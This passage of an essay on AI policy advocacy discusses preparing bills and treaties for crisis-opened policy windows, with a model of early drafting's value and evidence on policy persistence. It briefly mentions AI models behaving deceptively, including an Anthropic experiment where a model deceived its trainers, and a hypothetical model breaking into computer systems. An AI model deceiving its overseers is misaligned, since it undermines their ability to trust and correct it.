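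Friedman, for example, published an essay in 1953 arguing that markets should set exchange rates. His proposal was available when the system of fixed rates broke down in 1971, but governments tried a new set of fixed rates first. By 1973 the main currencies were floating.

*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to people who want radical policies, including on AI. According to the essay, congressional staff are easy to meet, but many agree in principle and then do nothing because they are waiting for an event that will raise the subject. Advocates who press a radical bill before then, without explaining how it could pass, may seem unserious to staff, who will then stay polite but stop listening. The essay recommends publishing predictions and proposals early, so that advocates can point to both when a crisis comes.

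Friedman's claim that "only a crisis" produces real change is stronger than Kingdon's. One commenter on the essay objected that the Trump administration had made many radical changes without a crisis. Kingdon's theory can explain those changes, because an election can also open a policy window. Advocates who took Friedman literally would prepare for disasters and neglect elections and legislative deadlines.

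### Agreements kept in reserve

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, extends the argument to international agreements. It argues that rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the power of AI companies make binding global rules nearly impossible for now. A serious AI crisis could briefly change that, so the paper recommends that governments prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties beforehand.

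Negotiators would agree on the scope, the main obligations and the technical language, and leave the hardest arguments over enforcement and cost-sharing for later. They would also write the treaty in modules so that, after an accident with autonomous weapons, for example, governments could adopt the part on weapons without agreeing on everything else. Existing organisations would enforce the treaty where possible, because setting up a new organisation takes years.

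The paper's example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, planet-warming gases used in refrigeration. A draft had existed for years before governments agreed. But no sudden disaster prompted the agreement, so it shows only that governments can adopt a draft years after it is written. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, which the paper also mentions, is a better example. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents and sending help in 1984 and 1985, and governments turned them into two conventions within five months of the explosion.

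Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to agree on red lines, which are kinds or levels of AI risk they consider unacceptable. Crossing one would trigger a prepared response, such as sharing information about a threat. Past experience with informal red lines is discouraging. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* points out that AI models have already done, or nearly done, things that might have seemed like reasons to stop in 2020, such as behaving deceptively. Elmore, in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, recalls that when an experiment at Anthropic showed a model deceiving its trainers, experts argued over whether this was the event they had warned about. A useful red line therefore needs a precise definition, someone with the authority to declare that a model has crossed it, and a consequence that governments have already accepted.

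The authority might come from the AI safety institutes. The paper recommends giving them a formal role in crisis response, and giving governments emergency powers that take effect under stated conditions and remain subject to the courts. China has taken a step in this direction. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to generative AI emergencies that September.

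Wilkinson and colleagues draw lessons from three crises. The 2008 financial crisis hurt every large economy. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond, and stricter international rules on bank capital followed. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre had enough expertise to coordinate the response, and the government later strengthened its arrangements, but few international rules followed. COVID-19 did far more harm than WannaCry, yet governments did not build a strong international system afterwards. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to a weak World Health Organization, distrust of experts and the dispute over where the virus came from.

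The paper concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when it harms all the major powers, its cause is clear, suitable institutions already exist and someone has the authority to act. Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most. COVID-19 also complicates the case for preparation. In October 2019 an international index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, and both then had very high death tolls. Having a plan did not ensure that leaders would follow it or that the public would trust those leaders.

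### The first days of a crisis

Some advocates want every AI policy organisation to keep a "February 2020" checklist, named after the weeks before most governments grasped what COVID-19 would do. Each organisation would choose the one to three crises it thinks most likely, write down who would do what in each, and update the list twice a year. The tasks have to be as specific as "call these four committee aides and send them this summary", rather than "go to Washington and talk to people".

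Staff can then work backwards from the list. If it includes a call to a senator's aide, the person who will make that call should get to know the aide now. Supporters of the checklist argue that officials have no time to learn in a crisis and fall back on what they know. Ben Bernanke, for example, had studied the Great Depression for much of his career before he had to respond to the crash of 2008. Supporters also report that such planning helped some groups respond to the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, but nobody seems to have compared those groups with groups that had no plan.

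*The Scramble*, a September 2026 essay, imagines a president who suddenly becomes alarmed about superintelligence and summons the heads of the AI companies. It expects the following days to be more like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days and involved about 15 advisers, than the talks on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took about three years. If the president wanted a deal with China to slow AI development, officials would have to use the satellites, spies, inspectors and export records they already had to check compliance.

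The essay estimates that fewer than 100 people work full time on verifying what AI developers do. It advises them to focus on methods that officials could use and trust immediately. More complex methods, such as cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, could wait until a first deal had brought in money and staff. This is a sensible way to divide scarce time, but it depends on the money arriving. Some methods may take years to develop however much governments spend, in which case work on them has to start before the crisis.

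### Knowing the legislative staff

Congressional aides have a lot of influence because they draft bills and advise members. Gabsherm argues that members take their cues from people they already trust, often their own staff, before they listen to outside experts. Advocacy groups that have spent years helping those aides are therefore most likely to get a quick hearing when a window opens.

This fits the LessWrong essay's observation that staff are easy to meet, because getting a meeting is much easier than earning trust. An aide with one afternoon to check a definition will probably call someone who has given accurate answers before, including some that did not help that person's cause. Aides also change jobs often, so a group that relies on one friendly contact may lose that contact before the window opens.

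The blogger Gabsherm presents the value of this preparation as a hypothesis to test. Gabsherm also concedes that the laws that followed the 2001 attacks, the 2008 crash and the SolarWinds hack came out of relationships inside government. These cases are therefore weak evidence that outside advocates can do the same.

### What to have ready

As an illustration, a bill could require AI companies to tell a federal agency when one of their models breaks into someone else's computer systems. Most of the work such a bill would need also applies to other proposals.

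An outside group drafting the bill has to decide which companies and models it covers, what counts as a break-in, how soon a company must report one, who may see the report, and what happens to a company that doesn't report. Congress's own drafting lawyers, who work only for members and committees, will probably rewrite the text, but writing it is still useful because it forces the group to make these decisions. Since preemption divided Congress in 2026, the group might prepare one version that displaces state reporting laws and one that leaves them alone.

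Most legislators will never read the full text, so they need a one-page summary. A sponsor may also need a version short enough to fit in a few paragraphs of a larger bill. Gabsherm recommends proposals that are short enough to anchor a negotiation and sound enough to survive expert scrutiny. The group should also decide beforehand what it could give up. For example, it might accept a 72-hour deadline instead of the 24 hours it asked for, but refuse to exempt models still in testing, because the Hugging Face breach involved a company's own models and not a customer's misuse of them.

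The bill needs sponsors, preferably one from each party on the committee that would handle it. At least one should be willing to act as the political entrepreneur. Advocates also need a rough cost estimate. The Congressional Budget Office usually estimates a bill's effect on the federal budget only after a committee has approved it. Before then, advocates can ask former officials how many people an agency would need to read the reports, and security firms how much companies would have to spend.

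Advocates also have to explain the problem before an incident happens. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system that kills thousands of intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has stopped following the story. Elmore concludes that people need a general understanding of AI's dangers beforehand, because nobody can predict the exact event. For the reporting bill, a group could publish a short guide explaining how investigators tell whether a model acted on its own, what records they need and who is qualified to check them. Journalists would then have something to consult besides the company's statement.

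### Planning for dates and for surprises

Some policy windows can be predicted. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, published in January 2026, Leicht (2026) correctly predicted that Congress would pass little on AI before the midterm elections. He expected a brief window to open after the new Congress met in January 2027 and to close towards the end of that year, as presidential candidates began to campaign on AI and lost interest in compromises that would take the issue away from them. In August 2026, he said in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that lawmakers in both parties still did not know what specific policies to ask for.

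Leicht expects legislators to use the window for subjects voters already care about, such as child safety and jobs. He thinks negotiators will drop a measure on advanced AI if it is merely attached to a bill on one of these subjects, so advocates should make it part of the bill's main purpose. A child-safety bill, for example, could require tests of whether a chatbot deceives or flatters its users. Those tests would protect children now, and regulators would learn something from them about more capable models. But a test designed for children's chatbots may reveal little about a model that can attack computer networks.

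*The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* is more hopeful about the campaign season and urges people concerned about AI to find and nominate a suitable candidate. The two views are compatible, because a primary campaign is a good time to get a promise from a candidate who may become president, even though it is hard to pass a bipartisan law then.

| Opening | When | What advocates need by then |
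|---|---|---|
| New Congress | January 2027 | Full text, and sponsors on the right committees |
| Annual defence bill | Committees usually draft it in spring or early summer | A short amendment that suits those committees |
| Presidential primaries | Campaigning from late 2027 | A promise that a candidate can explain in a sentence |
| Serious AI incident | Unknown | A one-page summary, an expert who can talk to reporters, and a list of people to call |

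### Private drafts and public arguments

A group can do much of this work in secret, which has some appeal because companies can support AI safety in general terms for years and then fight the first bill that would bind them. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how large parts of the tech industry fought California's SB 1047 in 2024, the same year OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with the federal AI Safety Institute.

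A commenter on Elmore's essay suggested keeping some proposals and messages in reserve until a window opens. Opponents would then have less time to organise, but the proposal would also skip softening up, so by Kingdon's account it would be less ready than its drafters think. It also may not stay secret, as happened when *Politico* published Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026.

A group preparing a proposal can publish the problem, the evidence and the main provisions so that people get used to them. It can show the full text early to congressional aides, agency lawyers and a few likely critics, who can suggest corrections. It has good reason to keep its fallback positions private, because opponents who know what it will concede will start bargaining from there. Hiding the draft would gain very little for an idea as familiar as licensing, which companies have been debating since 2023.

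### Out-of-date drafts and unexpected crises

AI changes so quickly that a bill may describe the wrong technology by the time it has political support. In *A Moving Target* (July 2025), Leicht doubted that governments were ready to regulate AI comprehensively. He compared the danger to the fall of Singapore in 1942, when Britain had prepared for an attack from the sea but the Japanese army came overland. Many of Singapore's heavy guns could turn inland, but most of their shells were meant for ships. A bill could similarly have a sound basic structure but fail because its details suit a different threat.

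Advocates can reduce this risk by putting the details that go out of date quickly into regulations that an agency can update, instead of the statute. A threshold for computing power or a list of required tests may need changing within a year. Rules about who receives an incident report, how a company can appeal and how the law protects whistleblowers should last much longer. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission change the act's computing threshold without a new law. But some legislators will object to giving an agency that much discretion, so the proposal may lose votes.

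The crisis may also be the wrong kind. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists eight conditions that an event must meet to produce an effective response. The event must be likely, early enough, shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development because of it, and a response must already be available. The essay finds that most of the events people expect would fail at least one of these conditions. For instance, investigators might never prove that AI had helped to create a pandemic, and governments might respond by using more AI in medicine. After a cyberattack, they might buy more AI for defence.

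The essay sets a high standard because it aims to halt the development of more powerful AI. The reporting bill would not need the public to turn against AI, because someone who wanted more AI for cyber defence could support it too. A proposal can also pass after a crisis that it only loosely matches. From 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver investigated the drug industry, mainly over high prices, and his bill also required companies to prove that new drugs worked. In 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mostly in Europe, had caused severe birth defects. The scandal revived his struggling bill, and Congress passed the proof requirement that October, although thalidomide's problem was safety, not effectiveness. Congress dropped Kefauver's main measures on prices.

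*AI Preparedness*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, tested policies against five scenarios for AI's future and kept 20 that performed well in all of them, so its proposals don't depend on one particular event. This is a good way to choose what to work on first, but it probably favours general measures, such as building government expertise, over a strict rule that would be very valuable in one scenario and useless in the others. Advocates may therefore want to prepare a few specialised proposals as well.

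### Hasty laws and richer opponents

A crisis can also give bad proposals a chance. Leicht fears that even the 2027 window could produce a poor law, because legislators will mainly want to show they have done something. He argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that the disruption AI causes may damage the political conditions good policy needs. After a wave of attacks with a freely downloadable model, for example, Congress might ban all such models, including the ones defenders use.

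Advocates reply that officials will act anyway, so it's better if they have a careful proposal ready. This is partly convincing, but preparation helps anyone who has prepared, and much of the PATRIOT Act came from measures that officials had wanted for years. Another commenter on the LessWrong essay warned that policymakers in a crisis should expect many ready-made proposals, from groups that vary widely in honesty. Advocates can at least write limits into any emergency powers they propose, such as an expiry date and a right to challenge the powers in court. They can also prepare arguments against the bad measures they expect others to propose.

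Companies will also have proposals ready, and more people to deliver them. Gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists on AI and hundreds of millions of dollars in political spending, while several government advisory bodies that might have passed on warnings about safety have closed or gone quiet. Not all of those lobbyists work for AI companies, and the companies often want different things. A crisis may also make legislators less willing to be seen helping the industry that caused it. Still, a prepared safety group will usually face a better-funded opponent that has also prepared, so early work can at most make the contest less uneven. It may help most with legislators who have small staffs, since they rely more on outside drafts, but companies know this too.

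### Acting too early, or waiting too long

An advocate who declares a crisis that turns out to be minor will find it harder to get attention for the next one. Supporters of the February 2020 checklist accept that one group's false alarm could hurt others, but they expect most groups to wait too long instead, for fear of looking foolish. A group can lower both risks by writing down in advance, while it can judge calmly, what kind of event would make it act. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* likewise suggests making predictions and commitments beforehand, although it warns that this work has dangers. A group that makes a specific prediction will gain or lose credibility depending on whether the prediction comes true.

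Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, thinks policy groups worry far too much about looking respectable. His organisation, ControlAI, tells politicians directly about the risk of extinction, and he says most of them have never heard of it. If he is right, the caution that the LessWrong essay recommends leaves politicians unaware of the risk. The two approaches are partly compatible, since a group can describe an extreme danger frankly and still ask for a bill that could pass.

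Other critics think that advocates who prepare for the next window neglect what they could do now. *The bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that good safety practices already exist and that governments don't enforce them because influential people mostly don't believe in the problem. Its author, who runs a think tank that tries to persuade such people, says readers should discount the argument for that reason. *Warning shots* adds that concern about AI has grown very quickly since the start of 2026 without a catastrophe. Governments have also acted on other dangers before a disaster. A commenter on *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* mentions the year 2000 computer bug and the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure the former Soviet Union's nuclear weapons.

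State legislatures are open to proposals now. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025. Much of the work described above, such as finding sponsors, answering critics and explaining the danger, is useful both for a bill this year and for one after a crisis. Even a bill that fails can serve as a trial bill, as SB 1047 did. But some work is useful only if a crisis comes, such as rehearsing the first 48 hours or drafting a treaty that no government will yet discuss. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* argues that the field has done too little of this work, given that even strong prevention efforts sometimes fail. A small group that does it will have less time for bills that might pass this year.

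## How much difference earlier drafting makes

Suppose a group finishes a bill on reporting AI incidents in January 2027, and Congress passes it that year. If Congress would otherwise have passed nearly the same bill from a Senate committee in 2029, the group has gained two years of incident reports. If Congress would otherwise have adopted a voluntary scheme and kept it for decades, the group has changed the policy itself. The second result matters far more, but news reports would look the same in both cases.

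People who evaluate advocacy have often assumed that it only makes change happen sooner. In 2020 the charity Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) tested paint on sale in Malawi and found high levels of lead. The country's Bureau of Standards then agreed to enforce its existing limits. In its cost-effectiveness analysis, LEEP (2021) assumed that enforcement would otherwise have come eight years later, and added, "This is a guess." On that assumption, the programme would save a year of healthy life, or the equivalent in income, for $14. The cost would be $21 if the charity had brought enforcement forward by only four years, and $12 if by twelve. Because Malawi already had limits when LEEP arrived, the charity contributed evidence of a problem rather than a draft rule.

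### Do missed chances come back?

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *How long do policy changes matter*, tested the speed-up assumption on more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly passed or rejected since 1900. When a vote is within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, the winning and losing proposals should be similar on average, so later differences are mostly due to the result of the vote. Many of the rejected policies became law in the following years or decades, but the gap then closed more slowly. A century after the vote, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had barely failed.

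Evaluators had typically credited a successful campaign with about five extra years of the policy. Freitas-Groff thinks the average is probably at least 100. One reader objected that evaluators may choose a short period to allow for other doubts, such as whether the policy works. Freitas-Groff accepted that this might justify a figure of 50 to 100 years, but still considered five to ten far too low.

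Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) made a similar comparison in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, using 1,640 local American referendums on buying or protecting open land. After a narrow defeat, nearly half of the towns tried again within five years, and more than a quarter passed a later measure. On average, though, their funding never caught up with that of towns that had passed a measure the first time.

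Both studies compare proposals that won with proposals that lost once they had reached a ballot, so they show how much difference winning makes, but not how much an early draft improves the odds of winning. They may also overstate how long AI laws would last. Freitas-Groff found that policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them, and that results were less persistent where interest grew after the vote. Interest in AI will probably keep growing. In a smaller sample from Congress, failed policies often passed later in a weaker form. An AI law could also stay in force long after the technology it describes has disappeared.

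### Why six months can be worth nothing or a great deal

Malawi's regulator could act as soon as it had the evidence, so finishing the paint tests a month earlier brought enforcement forward by about a month. For a proposal that needs a policy window, the gain from finishing early depends on when a window opens. If a group finishes its bill in March instead of September and no window opens in between, it gains only some extra time for softening up. If a window opens in June and closes in August, the group has a bill to offer only because it finished early.

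A group that misses the window may have to wait for the next one. The towns in the land study could put a new question to voters fairly soon, but advocates in Washington can't control when the next crisis comes. A rival proposal may also become law in the meantime. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047, warned that early policy choices shape long-term outcomes. If narrow victories last as long as Freitas-Groff found, a weak law that passes first could block a better one for decades.

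### An illustrative model

A simple model can show how these considerations combine. The numbers below are invented for illustration and do not come from data. Suppose windows for a subject open at random, at an average rate of r per year, and a finished proposal stays usable for S years. When a window opens, the proposal's main terms become law with chance a if the proposal is ready and chance b if it isn't. The second chance is above zero because officials sometimes write something acceptable during the window, as the Treasury did in 2008. Finally, q is the chance that someone else has an equivalent proposal ready, in which case the group's own draft adds nothing. The gain from preparing is then:

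gain = (1 − e^(−rS)) × (a − b) × (1 − q)

The first bracket is the chance that at least one window opens while the proposal is usable. The second is the improvement from having the proposal ready, and the third is the chance that nobody else would have supplied one.

Suppose a window opens every two years on average (r = 0.5), a proposal lasts two years (S = 2), a = 0.20, b = 0.05 and q = 0.6. The gain is then 0.632 × 0.15 × 0.4, or about 0.038. Preparing would raise the chance of adoption by just under four percentage points, or about one changed outcome for every 26 such proposals.

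The model also gives the probability that a six-month head start makes a difference. The chance that a window opens in those six months is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22 per cent. Suppose the proposal goes out of date on the same day whether the group finishes it early or late, and that finishing late leaves 18 months of use. The chance that another window opens in those 18 months is 53 per cent. The head start therefore has about a 12 per cent chance of letting the group use an earlier window when it would have had a later one anyway, and a 10 per cent chance of letting it use a window when it would otherwise have had none. The other 78 per cent of the time, the head start makes no difference.

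The next table halves and doubles each input, one at a time, except that q can't be doubled because a probability can't exceed 1.

| Input | Lower value | Gain (percentage points) | Higher value | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows per year (r) | 0.25 | 2.4 | 1 | 5.2 |
| Years the proposal stays usable (S) | 1 | 2.4 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Chance of adoption if ready (a) | 0.10 | 1.3 | 0.40 | 8.8 |
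| Chance of adoption if not ready (b) | 0.025 | 4.4 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Chance of an equivalent elsewhere (q) | 0.3 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The gain depends most on the chance that a ready proposal is adopted (a) and the chance that someone else has an equivalent (q). Raising q by a tenth, from 0.60 to 0.66, cuts the gain by 15 per cent, and raising a by a tenth increases it by 13 per cent. A tenth more windows, or a proposal that lasts a tenth longer, adds only 5 or 6 per cent. Even if a window were certain to open, the gain could not exceed six percentage points if the other values stayed the same. On these numbers, a group would do better to find a sponsor or choose a neglected subject than to finish a common proposal slightly sooner.

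### How large is the advantage of being ready?

Published estimates of what advocacy adds differ widely. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* describes a method for scoring a campaign on nine conditions, including an open policy window and a feasible solution. Evaluators score the conditions as they are now and as they expect them to be after the campaign, convert each set of scores into a chance of success, and take the difference. For the Hewlett Foundation, which was considering grants for clean electricity in an American state, they estimated a 90 per cent chance of success with the grants and put the grantees' contribution at 50 percentage points. For a second effort in the state, the figures were 70 per cent and 25 points.

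These forecasts were for whole campaigns and, according to the article, have large margins of error. A ready proposal is only one of the nine conditions, so its own effect should be much smaller. The method also averages the scores for the window, the institutions and the solution, so an open window can partly make up for having no solution, which Kingdon would have disputed.

Measured effects of lobbying are far smaller. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) uses all federal energy legislation in the Congress of 2007 and 2008 to estimate how much companies' spending changed a policy's chance of enactment. The average change was 0.05 percentage points, according to Kang's slides on the research, *Lobbying for Power*. It was that small partly because opposing companies' efforts cancelled out. If the advantage of being ready were equally small,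 the model's gain would fall to about one changed outcome in 8,000.

Kang studied spending on lobbying, not the effect of having a finished proposal, and most of the companies were probably arguing over bills that somebody had already written. But the result is a useful warning for a safety group that expects well-funded opponents. Even a tiny effect can be worth paying for when the stakes are high, and Kang estimated that the major energy companies earned an average return of over 130 per cent on their lobbying.

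### What the model leaves out

Some windows open on a schedule. A draft finished in January can go into that year's defence bill, while one finished in July may have to wait for the next, so finishing six months earlier can bring a proposal into law a year sooner. Finishing in August instead of the following January may gain nothing, because both drafts would be ready for the same bill. Other bills also carry added measures. Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* (LegBranch, 2018) found that about half of all bills that become law do so inside another bill. For example, the health reform act of 2010 included rules on nursing-home transparency that members of both parties had worked on in committee for years.

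The model also assumes that a proposal gets only one try. If every window brought an independent chance, the gain in the main example would rise from 3.8 to 5.3 points. But failures tend to repeat, because the senator who blocked a bill last year will probably block it again. Equivalent proposals can also fail for the same reason. If five groups all define a dangerous AI model by the computing power used to train it, and the next crisis involves a small model, none of the five drafts can replace the others. A low q may also come with a low a, because experienced advocates may neglect a subject they think is hopeless.

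The formula counts every adopted law as a benefit, although a bad law can do harm. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, note that detailed rules for a new technology risk freezing early assumptions into law. If a quarter of the laws a group gets adopted each do as much harm as each of the others does good, the expected benefit is halved. Starting early should reduce the share of harmful laws by allowing more time to draft, a benefit the formula leaves out.

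Careful drafting beforehand also makes less difference if Congress soon amends a hurried law to fix its flaws. But amendments can also undo good work. Teles and Schmitt (2011), in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, contrast airline deregulation, which survived strong early opposition, with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which was gradually undone. They advise funders to ask whether advocates have a plan for protecting what they win.

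### Who gets the credit

In the mid-1960s Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a bill to strengthen federal regulation of car safety, but it made no progress in committee. The committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, who was looking for an issue to champion, introduced his own bill early the next year. It used much of Ribicoff's language and became law in 1966. Casas and his colleagues use this case to show why counting a senator's successful bills is a poor measure of influence. Ribicoff's text mattered, but Magnuson controlled the agenda, and his staff could perhaps have written a bill without it.

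Asking what would have happened without each contributor does not always divide the credit for a law sensibly. If a law needed both a drafter and a powerful sponsor, it would have failed if either had been missing, so each can claim full credit. If three groups had equivalent drafts, removing any one group would have changed nothing, so none can claim credit, even though Congress might have had no text if all three had been missing. A funder who adds up these claims may count the same law several times or not at all.

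Founders Pledge's *How we think about expected impact in climate philanthropy* lists similar doubts about its own grants, including whether someone else would have paid for the work and whether it changed policy at all. Teles and Schmitt think evaluating a single project is almost impossible. They suggest that dumb luck may be the main reason Congress passed health reform in 2010 but not a climate law, since both campaigns had prepared for years. They would judge a funder's whole set of grants over a long period, and look at whether the organisations adapt well. Judging grants together fits the small gains in the model, because a group could prepare well and still see 25 of its 26 proposals make no difference.

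Evaluators can examine a single campaign using contribution analysis. They set out how the advocates' work should have led to the decision, then look for evidence of each step and for other explanations. Kane, Levine and colleagues, in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, consider the method promising but say that advocacy evaluation has lacked rigorous examples of how to study cause and effect. Emails showing that a committee aide copied a group's definition would be good evidence that the group affected the text, but they would not show what the aide would have written otherwise.

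### What could supply better numbers

Researchers could estimate r from a list of windows compiled without regard to their results. To estimate S, they could ask specialists which provisions in old drafts would still work. They could also use software that detects copied text to see how long a provision stays in use, although the work by Casas and his colleagues covered only whole bills copied within a single Congress.

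Estimating the chances a and b requires data on windows with and without a ready proposal. If the true values were 0.20 and 0.05, a study would need about 75 windows of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A single subject with a window every two years would take 300 years to produce those 150 windows, so researchers would have to combine data from many subjects or states.

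Measuring the effect of earlier drafting also requires the right comparison. Brookings' *ALEC's Influence over Lawmaking in State Legislatures* (2013) found that 12 of 132 state bills copied from ALEC models became law, or 9 per cent, and called this strikingly high because Congress had passed under 2 per cent of its bills. But state legislatures pass about a fifth of their bills, so the copied bills passed at about half the usual state rate.

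q probably varies most from one proposal to another. LEEP knew of nobody else working on lead paint in Malawi, so its q was close to zero. A group drafting another general transparency bill should assume that q is high, because many AI bills are already before American legislatures. A researcher could search bills and think-tank papers from before a window for proposals that would have done the same job. Software that looks for copied text would miss an equivalent written independently in different words. Carvão and colleagues built a tool that scores how much a bill emphasises aims such as safety or competition, but two bills with the same aims can impose different duties. Someone would still have to read the proposals and judge whether one could have replaced the other.
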